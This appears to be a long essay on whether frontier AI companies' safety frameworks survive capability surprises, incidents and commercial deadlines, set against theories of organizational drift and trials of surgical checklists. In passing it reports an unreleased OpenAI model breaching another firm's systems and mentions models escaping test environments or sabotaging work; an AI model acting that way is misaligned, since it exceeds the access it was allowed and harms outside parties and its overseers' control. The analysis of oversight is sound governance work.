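# Do frontier AI safety commitments hold under crisis pressure?

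## What the companies have promised, and what it means for a promise to work

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities in these models to required safeguards. The rules address large-scale dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, cyberattacks at scale, and AI research that moves too fast for people to oversee. In a framework, the company promises, before it has a model, to restrict it, delay it or stop building it if it can do certain specified things.

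Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Most of the other frameworks stem from the AI summit in Seoul later that May, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. In a progress update just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) pointed to the framework it already had. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The features it lists as common include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and arrangements for oversight and for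 updating the policy.

The frameworks are voluntary, as Anthropic (2026) said of its own when announcing version 3.0. Some governments now impose related legal duties, which OpenAI covers in a separate document, but OpenAI (2026) said its voluntary framework was still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Whether such a promise holds when keeping it would hurt the company depends on people and procedures as much as on wording. This section covers the procedures first, because they determine where pressure can affect decisions.

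### From test to release decision

OpenAI's version is the easiest to follow from start to finish. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. The company was still applying its thresholds in September 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets a high bar for "severe harm": thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

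Each area has two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards, restriction or a stop. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks from them.

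OpenAI runs automated tests on every model in scope before deployment, and has decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive" with human experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) illustrates this expert work. In tests against a hardened browser, Astra, then an unreleased model, found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

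Testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that almost never refuses and the best tools available. Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers did not find it.

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company considers safeguards, which are any measures that lower the risk from the model, such as access limits, monitoring, isolation, and protection of its weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model). A Safeguards Report describes each way severe harm could occur, the measure that blocks it, the evidence that the measure works, and the remaining risk. The report must cover both malicious users and a misaligned model, which acts against its developers' intentions without anyone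 asking it to. The advisory group then recommends release, further testing, or tighter conditions.

Throughout the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no number for what counts as sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety practices, preferred version 2 to its predecessor but objected that it gives no level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment". A precise figure would arguably be worse than none, because nobody knows how to measure the risk. But without one, much of the promise depends on somebody's judgment at the time, which pressure to meet a launch date can influence more easily than it could change a fixed number.

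Rules about release don't address the danger a model poses inside the laboratory, so at the High threshold OpenAI also requires security controls during development. In cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use as well. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 doesn't contain that standard and gives only illustrations for the High level. The length of a halt therefore depends partly on how quickly OpenAI can write the Critical standard.

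OpenAI added more demanding rules for training in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and tests in which models use tools. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This instruction is much more specific than "sufficiently minimize" because it sets a deadline and makes pausing the default. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing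 any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and it can act without the group, which in the framework's words has no ability to "filibuster". The board can reverse the leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports.

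So leadership can overrule advice to wait, and the board can overrule a decision to go ahead. The framework does not give anyone below the chief executive stop authority, which is the recognized power of a named person or team to halt work without first getting agreement from those the halt would hurt. The 30-minute rule comes closer, but only for training and testing. It is also not entirely clear who now prepares the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

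Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, names four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in sensitive positions that could plausibly carry out sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research, above all AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic says that, on its own, it "cannot commit to following" the industry column. It reasons that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

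The main instrument is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, approve each report and make the final decision on the development and deployment plans that follow from it. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board.

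The one important exception is that the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose the danger anyway. This requirement is well placed because a company under competitive pressure will turn to that argument. The Trust can also request an outside review of any report.

Before release, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing protections against weapons misuse, including filters on the model's conversations and controls on who may bypass them. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analyzed, it must publish a risk analysis of the new model. During development, its duties are mostly to monitor and disclose. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier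 models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

Anthropic has a firm duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make a strong case that they have contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic must then match them. Neither covers the ordinary situation, a close race against rivals whose precautions are uneven or unknown, in which Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause.

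The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company holds back general release until an internal governance body finds the case adequate. This version extended the review to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Authority lies with corporate councils more than with a single named executive, and the framework gives nobody outside Google a veto.

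OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the company has met them.

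### Three kinds of pressure

A framework faces little difficulty while models improve on schedule and nothing breaks. Three kinds of event change that.

A capability surprise is the discovery that a model can do something dangerous earlier or better than its developer had planned for. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level in Astra. It had not yet updated the framework. Surprises mostly hurt preparation, because the tests may be too easy for the new model and the safeguards the rule requires may not be ready.

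An incident is an event in which something has already gone wrong, such as a model escaping its test environment, a user carrying out an attack with the model's help, or a thief taking its weights. In one incident, which Axios reported alongside the news about Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A company responding to an incident may have only hours to act and incomplete facts, and the people who understand the system best may be the ones whose work caused the problem.

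A commercial deadline makes caution more costly, even if the danger hasn't changed. A launch date is close, a large customer is waiting, or a rival has just released something better. This pressure builds more slowly than the pressure from an incident, and is in some ways harder to resist, since no single day feels like an emergency and every small concession has a business reason. The three kinds of pressure can also occur together. OpenAI dealt with the aftermath of the breach and the finding about Astra within the same few weeks.

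### Four steps, and an invented case

A promise works under any of these pressures only if four conditions are met. Someone must notice the danger (detection), and someone with authority must act on it (decision). The measure they choose must work in time (execution). The company must not later drop or weaken the rule to avoid the burden of following it (persistence).

Take an imaginary company, Calder. Its framework bars general release of any model that can take over a well-defended network on its own, until outside attackers have tried and failed to get past the safeguards. Calder plans to launch its new model on October 14, and a large bank has already signed a contract.

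On October 2 a tester tries the model on a practice network. It takes full control in 9 of 20 attempts, where the previous model managed none. She reports the result that afternoon, so detection has worked. Calder's head of safety, who can hold a release without asking the sales side, decides that only thirty vetted security firms will get the model for now. Engineers close off general access and then try to get in from outside. They find a forgotten test server that still answers requests and shut it down the same evening, so execution has worked too. If they hadn't checked, the restriction would have been a paper control, a safety measure that exists in documents but does not work as described when needed.

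In November a competitor releases a comparable model to everyone, and the bank threatens to leave. Calder's leadership revises the framework so that the threshold applies only to models that succeed in most attempts. The model succeeded in nine out of twenty, or 45%, so it no longer crosses the threshold, and Calder puts it on general sale before any outside attacker has tried the safeguards. An auditor who compared Calder's conduct on any given date with the rules in force that day would find no violation. The promise has still failed at the fourth step, and customers now have the same model that the head of safety held back in October.

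Not every revision is a failure of this kind. Thresholds are hard to define, and a company that never corrected a poor definition would be keeping a bad rule. For example, one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI's contribution to double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. It is hard to tell whether this has happened and whether AI caused it, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

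Calder's revision differs from an honest one in the information behind it. Between October and November, Calder learned what the restriction cost but nothing new about how dangerous its model was. If the model had scored 9 out of 20 with no bank or rival involved, nobody would have thought of rewriting the threshold. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison, but they can look at the timing of a change and the reasons the company gives.

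Another way to judge whether a commitment will persist is to look at who can change it. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and leadership makes the final decision, as with releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Someone at Anthropic who wants to change a rule that blocks a launch therefore needs approval from one more body, which should make the rule somewhat more likely to persist if the board is willing to refuse.

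### Why an untested promise is weak evidence

In their first years, the frameworks required little of the companies. OpenAI said in April 2025 that until then its models' "own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Anthropic's record from the same period is similar. Its October 2024 review of the first year, kept on the page where it logs policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), reports that the company finished one round of evaluations three days late, left some basic techniques out of its tests and departed from the policy's text in a couple of other ways. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. Its candor is welcome, but we can learn from such a record only how a company handles paperwork, and almost nothing about how it would handle a halted launch.

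As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks a company's framework is equally likely to be sturdy or flimsy. When keeping the promise is easy, a company with a sturdy framework keeps it 99% of the time and one with a flimsy framework 95%. Seeing the company keep its promise then raises the observer's confidence that the framework is sturdy from 50% to only 51% (0.99 divided by 0.99 + 0.95). If keeping the promise is hard, and the figures are 90% and 30%, seeing the company keep it raises that confidence from 50% to 75%, and seeing the company break it lowers that confidence from 50% to 12.5%. A long run of easy successes adds up to strong evidence only if each one is a separate test, and most aren't, because a model that comes nowhere near a threshold does not test the rule about crossing it.

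Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment, and pressure can influence that judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so the example is not damning. But when a company reports that no model has crossed a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether no model was dangerous enough to trigger the rule or the company favored an interpretation under which none was.

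The useful evidence therefore comes from choices that require a company to sacrifice something, though these also need careful interpretation. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI made it just after one of its models had broken into another firm's systems, when carrying on as before would also have harmed the company.

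## Theories of why written safety rules fail under pressure

Economists and safety researchers have studied for decades when a written rule is enough to make an organization stop. The economists' answer is the simplest place to start because it applies even when everyone knows the rule, understands the danger and thinks clearly.

### Promises that become costly to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) asked why sensible governments end up with bad policies. In one example, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a certain flood plain. If people were sure it would never pay for dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government's best option will be to protect them, so they build, and the government puts up the levees. The government makes a reasonable choice at each point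 but gets the outcome it wanted to avoid.

Their other example, patents, is closer to a company's safety promise. A government offers inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will do the work. Once the invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, because the offer has already encouraged the work and the monopoly now only restricts who can use the result. A lab that promises to pause at a dangerous capability gains goodwill from legislators, recruits and customers straight away. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the lab has already had much of that benefit but has yet to take the losses from pausing.

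Kydland and Prescott show this mathematically with a two-period model. In the first period, the best plan takes into account all the effects of the later policy, including how it changes what people do in the first period and how those actions affect welfare. By the second period, people have already acted, so the policymaker considers only what the choice can still affect. The two choices agree only if the later policy has no effect on people's earlier actions or those actions have no effect on welfare. The problem arises even if policymakers are not shortsighted or, in Kydland and Prescott's words, "stupid or evil", so wiser leaders would face it too.

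Some invented figures show how this works for a lab. Suppose the lab would lose 100 by pausing. If it continues, its own share of the expected harm is 40 and it loses 20 in trust for breaking its word. That total of 60 is less than 100, so the lab continues. If it would lose 70 in trust instead, the total would be 110 and the lab would pause. With these figures, the promise changes the lab's decision only if the loss of trust is greater than 60.

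The 40 is only the lab's share of the harm. If outsiders bear nine tenths of the total, the total is 400, and society would want the pause even though the lab doesn't. So a lab has an ordinary conflict of interest in addition to the problem Kydland and Prescott describe, which would arise even for a government that cared only about the public.

A lab that can amend its promise loses less by breaking it. Suppose the lab amends its framework first, as the imaginary company Calder did, and loses only 25 in trust. Continuing then brings a total loss of 65, less than it would lose by pausing, so the lab continues. A rival's launch can also lead the lab to continue, by increasing the loss from pausing. If that loss rises to 130, even a penalty of 70 for breaking the promise is too small to stop the lab, because its total loss from continuing is only 110. A lab that kept its promise at one launch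 may therefore break it at a more valuable one without having become less honest.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for instance, that Congress could pass rules for taxes and money that take effect only after two years. A similar delay on loosening a safety framework would have stopped Calder, whose revision was useful only because it applied immediately to the model Calder wanted to sell. The emergency exception is a weak point, since a lab losing customers to a rival can easily call that an emergency.

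The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a binding rule can still be flexible if policymakers decide beforehand how they will respond to different circumstances. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals is partly such a rule, though it leaves the judgment to OpenAI.

### How practice moves away from the rule

In the economic account, someone compares 60 with 100 and makes a decision, but in many accidents investigators can't find such a decision. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone having made one.

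Rasmussen describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: financial failure, unbearable workload, and accidents. Rules always leave people some choice about how to do a job, and people try out variations. Managers reward the cheaper variations and workers prefer the easier ones, which pushes everyday practice away from financial failure and unbearable workload and toward the accident boundary.

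People rarely notice this movement, because hazardous systems have several layers of defense. Someone who skips a check saves time immediately and sees no harm, since the other layers still work. Under constant cost pressure, the layers tend to decay together. The danger of one shortcut also depends on shortcuts in other departments, which the person taking it can't see. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. His chart of the causes includes extra equipment, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, schedule pressure and a changed docking procedure, with different people responsible for different items. He concludes that if someone had prevented the final slip in an accident like this, another slip would probably have caused an accident later.

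This theory gives little reason to trust two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns, because people tend to use up the extra margin and a campaign works only while somebody keeps pushing it. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation is and let them practice near it. That would be hard for an AI lab, whose tests may not show how close a model is to the boundary.

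Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, described a similar process in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his book about two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. He attributes the accident to "practical drift", his name for procedural drift, the gradual movement of everyday practice away from the written rule. Planners write rules for a whole operation, and each unit adjusts the ones that don't suit its own work. Nothing bad happens, so the adjusted version becomes normal. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a course text on industrial risk, quotes Snook's description of such changes as "legitimized through unremarkable repetition". Each unit still assumes that the others follow the written version. The mismatch does no harm until a rare situation arises in which the units depend on one another.

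In Snook's theory, written safety rules can fail without much commercial pressure. Local convenience and a long quiet period are enough. Emergency procedures are especially vulnerable because staff rarely use them, so they rarely discover that another team has changed its part.

A second group of researchers thinks these theories are wrong about departures from the rules. The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes work as imagined, which is what the people writing a procedure expect, from work as done. Procedures are always incomplete, so workers adjust them to the conditions they find, and in Hollnagel's view these adjustments are usually the reason things go right. He calls the normal result "a drift to success". Rasmussen would accept part of this, since he notes that civil servants can go on strike just by following all their rules. If Hollnagel is right, enforcing a badly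 designed procedure more strictly can make work less safe, and managers who know only the written procedure will misjudge how safe the work is.

Hollnagel's objection exposes a weakness in the evidence for drift. Investigators start from an accident and look backward for departures from the rules. They would probably have found such departures at a plant where nothing went wrong, too. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker makes this point in a passage that *Rasmussen and practical drift* also quotes. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, observe that after a disaster the victims' lawyers invariably find a "smoking gun" of neglected warnings. For example, plants in Ohio and Switzerland had gone through the same sequence of events before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. But a case study of one disaster doesn't show how often similar warnings were not followed by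 a disaster.

The objection is weaker for the rules in safety frameworks, because a drift to success depends on feedback. A worker who adjusts a daily task soon learns whether the adjustment works, but a lab that relaxes its rule for a Critical model may learn nothing until the harm is severe.

### How a warning becomes normal

An organization can also become less safe while everyone follows the rules. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published 1996) examines NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after a booster seal failed. Vaughan, a sociologist, had expected to find misconduct, but she reports that the apparent violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). For instance, the official investigators mistook managers' use of a formal waiver process for recklessness.

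Vaughan found a process she called the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a warning sign as acceptable because earlier ones did no harm. Engineers see a sign of danger, and officials record it as one. After the engineers review the evidence, the officials formally accept the risk and the shuttle flies. When it returns safely, the damage they accepted becomes the standard for judging the next flight.

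In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the signs didn't alarm experts. Some were mixed because a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Others were weak because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. The rest were so frequent that they looked like the machine's normal behavior.

NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule left no room for a thorough study of ambiguous ones. Senior reviewers couldn't correct the error because they relied on the project teams' own analysis. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", and it can happen without anyone hiding anything. After the accident, NASA set up a new safety office, but the local safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw.

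In the invented payoff example, normalization changes the staff's estimate of the lab's share of the harm, which starts at 40. With a penalty of 70 for breaking its promise, the lab would lose 110 by continuing, so it pauses. If a year of warnings with no resulting harm leads staff to lower their estimate to 25, the loss from continuing falls to 95 and the lab goes ahead. A larger penalty might not help, since the staff may sincerely believe that the model is below the threshold and that they are keeping their word.

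### Plans that could not have worked

Some rules would fail even if everyone followed them. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents", which persuade audiences that experts have a danger under control when nobody has the experience to know whether they do. Organizations produce these plans when regulators or the public want reassurance about a disaster the organization has never handled. Planners borrow assumptions from smaller, familiar events, regulators approve the plan, and everyone treats it as proof of readiness.

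Clarke developed the idea after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* examines the response plan of Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium. The plan was 248 pages long, and perhaps two thirds of it was maps and equipment lists. State regulators had insisted on a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels, which Alyeska covered in two pages. Its planners assumed low waves, light wind and flawless communication, and expected to recover half the oil at sea.

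Much of the oil spill response plan existed only on paper. When the tanker lost 260,000 barrels, workers had already unloaded the floating barriers from the only barge that could carry them, and reloading delayed it by 10 hours. Responders needed nearly 500,000 gallons of chemical dispersant but had only 4,000 on hand. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour kept boats and aircraft away.

Clarke doesn't blame greed alone for this, since regulators had approved the plan too. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) complains that Clarke is inconsistent about whether fantasy documents do nothing or add to the danger by making people less vigilant. Guillén suspects they add to it. He also notes that Clarke describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm, so the theory isn't an argument against planning.

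David Woods, an American researcher who worked with Hollnagel, argues that every plan covers a limited range of events and that sooner or later something falls outside it. People then have to improvise with whatever spare time, staff and authority they have. Woods calls the ability to stretch in this way "graceful extensibility". If the problem grows faster than people can bring in these reserves, their performance can collapse suddenly. Managers tend to cut reserves in quiet periods, when spare capacity looks wasteful. Two labs with identical frameworks could therefore perform very differently in a crisis, depending on the reserves each has kept.

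Some supporting evidence comes from software operations. *STELLA*, a workshop report by SNAFUcatchers, compares incidents that could have caused outages but that responders at several organizations contained. The participants chose successes, so these cases have the opposite bias to accident inquiries. Improvised responses may be just as common in failures.

Woods's advice to give people discretion seems to conflict with Kydland and Prescott's advice to remove it. A lab could follow both by fixing in advance the conditions under which it must stop and letting engineers decide how to contain the problem.

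### Organizations that keep their discipline

Pressure does not always erode rules, or aircraft carriers would have far more accidents than they do. In the 1980s Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley began studying carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which they called high-reliability organizations. These organizations train constantly, duplicate important checks and encourage people to report mistakes. When work speeds up, authority passes from the highest-ranking person to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck has stop authority, the power to halt operations.

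Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned this research into general advice in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). The organizations they admire treat a small failure as a sign of a larger one, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to front-line work. They also prepare to recover from errors and defer to expertise over rank. A group with these habits would treat a near miss as bad news, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied took it as reassurance.

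Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that good management can't prevent every accident in some systems, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads too fast for people to intervene. Extra safeguards add more parts and more interactions. Such systems also need both local freedom to deal with surprises and strict central control to act quickly, and these two needs conflict.

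Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, a case that should favor high-reliability theory. He found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear on a fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was meant as a safeguard, but because of a wiring fault, it sent pilots at an airfield in Wisconsin running to nuclear-armed interceptors. Sagan also found that organizations often protected their reputations instead of learning from such events.

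La Porte replied that his group had never claimed accidents were impossible. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since an organization can have very few accidents and still be unable to rule out the worst one. The bigger difficulty for AI labs is that they mostly lack the conditions under which carrier crews stay disciplined under load. Those crews repeat similar operations thousands of times with equipment they know well, while a lab may have a substantially new model every few months.

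### What each theory predicts for an AI lab

| Theory | Prediction for a lab | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Costly promises | The lab drops or rewrites a rule when obeying it becomes the more expensive choice | The lab accepts a large loss to keep a rule it could have rewritten cheaply |
| Migration toward the boundary | Competition shortens tests and thins out safeguards without any decision to lower standards | Testing time and staffing hold up through several contested launches without outside compulsion |
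| Practical drift | After a long quiet period, an emergency procedure breaks down between teams | Teams carry out the written procedure correctly at its first unannounced use in years |
| Normalization of deviance | Each harmless warning makes the next one less alarming, with all the paperwork in order | The tenth harmless warning gets as serious a response as the first |
| Work as done | Staff handle trouble through adjustments that appear in no document | Teams that follow the text exactly do better than teams that adapt it |
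| Fantasy documents | The real event is harsher than the planners assumed, and key measures fail | Measures work as described in the first severe event |
| Capacity to adapt | Labs with spare people and time handle surprises better than equally well-documented labs without them | Labs working at full stretch do just as well |
| High reliability | A lab that trains constantly and lets junior staff stop work keeps its standards at launch | Standards slip at such a lab anyway |
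| Normal accidents | Some safeguards cause or conceal serious incidents | Safeguards accumulate, and serious incidents fall without new ones arising from the safeguards |

Drift theories are the hardest to test, because a believer can attribute any accident to drift and explain any quiet period as drift that hasn't yet done harm. A fair test needs measurements from before an incident, such as days spent on testing or the number of waivers granted. Labs rarely publish these, but they do publish dated revisions of their frameworks. Deliberate rewriting will therefore be easier to find in the public record than drift, even if drift is more common.

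## Trials of checklists and drills, and the exercises AI companies run

The theories disagree about how people treat a written procedure when they need it. Hospitals and airlines offer better evidence on this than accident histories, which can't settle the question because investigators write them after something has gone wrong. A large hospital performs the same operations thousands of times, and a pilot can lose control of a simulator without hurting anyone. Researchers can compare people who had a procedure with people who didn't, and crews who knew what would happen with crews who didn't.

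### The surgical checklist

The best-known safety checklist in medicine comes from the World Health Organization (WHO). It has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves by name, confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and check that antibiotics were given on time. At the end they count the sponges and needles.

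*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to a rural district hospital in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterward. The share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in the hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. This was a large effect for a tool that costs almost nothing, and thousands of hospitals soon adopted it.

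But the eight hospitals got much more than a checklist. Each had a local investigator to lead the project, managers who had agreed to support it, and a full-time data collector with no clinical duties. The main investigators visited each site and told it where its existing practice fell short. The trial covered only one to four operating rooms per hospital, so the people running it could know almost everyone involved.

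The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so it can't separate the checklist's effect from anything else that improved during those months. The results are also weaker in the richer countries, where deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers tracked six basic safety measures, and staff carried out all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% after. Complications fell by more than a third even though more than two patients in five still missed at least one measure. Perhaps the checklist works mainly by getting people to talk to one another, or something besides the checklist was helping.

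A much larger test took place in Ontario, where the health ministry began requiring hospitals in 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months starting three months after adoption. It covered 101 hospitals, with 109,341 procedures before adoption and 106,370 after.

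The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced both. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterward, but three had significantly more. Hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

### Why the mandate made no measurable difference

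The surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team helped the WHO develop the checklist, objected to the Ontario study in *When checklists work and when they don't*. He argued that it was too small, that it measured results too early, and that many teams were probably not using the checklist at all.

The Ontario study's margin of error runs from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The study therefore couldn't distinguish a modest benefit from none, as Gawande says, but it does rule out anything close to the halving in the WHO trial. Gawande also objects that a fifth of the operations were on eyes, where hardly anyone dies, but the result was similar among patients who stayed in the hospital, whose risk was higher. Their death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a drop of about 8%.

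The timing objection is awkward for Gawande because his own team began counting results during the first week of checklist use and found a large improvement. He replies that a few operating rooms with eager leaders can change in weeks, but a whole health system takes longer. He notes that deaths began to fall only after three months in a US Department of Veterans Affairs program.

His last objection is the most convincing. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and a founder of the patient safety field, made the same point in an editorial. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes his explanation that the checklist "was not actually used". Ontario's hospitals counted their own compliance, usually through a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse. In Britain, hospitals under a similar mandate also reported almost universal adoption, but according to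 Gawande, observers found staff following the critical elements in 9% of cases.

As a rough calculation, suppose the checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the WHO trial, wherever teams take it as seriously as that trial's teams did, and has no effect elsewhere. Ontario's fall of about 8.5% would then mean that teams used the checklist that seriously in roughly 18% of its surgery (8.5 divided by 47). But the same fall would fit a checklist that everybody used and that barely works. Urbach and colleagues can't distinguish the two possibilities because they had no independent observations of what teams did.

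Gawande goes too far when he describes the Ontario effort as involving no team training, because 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some special intervention or educational program. But the province had no required or standard training, and nobody knows how good the local programs were.

Looking only at teams that completed the checklist doesn't solve the problem. In one Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, patients' odds of dying were about a quarter of what they had been before the checklist if their teams completed all of it, and about 57% higher than before if their teams completed none of it. Skipping a checklist can't make patients sicker than they were before it existed, so the gap must come largely from differences between the patients or the teams. For example, staff rushing to stop a hemorrhage have less time to go through a checklist.

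The closest thing to a fair test took place in Norway, where Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*) drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties in two hospitals would start using the checklist. They compared each specialty's results before and after it started, and the staggered dates made it harder to mistake a general improvement in surgery for an effect of the checklist. The complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but there were so few deaths that this could have been chance.

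The two sides debated the checklist in the *BMJ* five years later, in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Urbach and his fellow surgeon Justin Dimick objected that the Norwegian result left out about a quarter of the patients who should have had the checklist, because their teams had skipped some or all of it. But Haugen and colleagues had also calculated the result with those patients included, and complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 when teams used the whole checklist. It is harder to answer a second objection, that the doctors who recorded the complications could know whether their team was using the checklist, although the researchers hadn't told clinicians which outcomes they were measuring.

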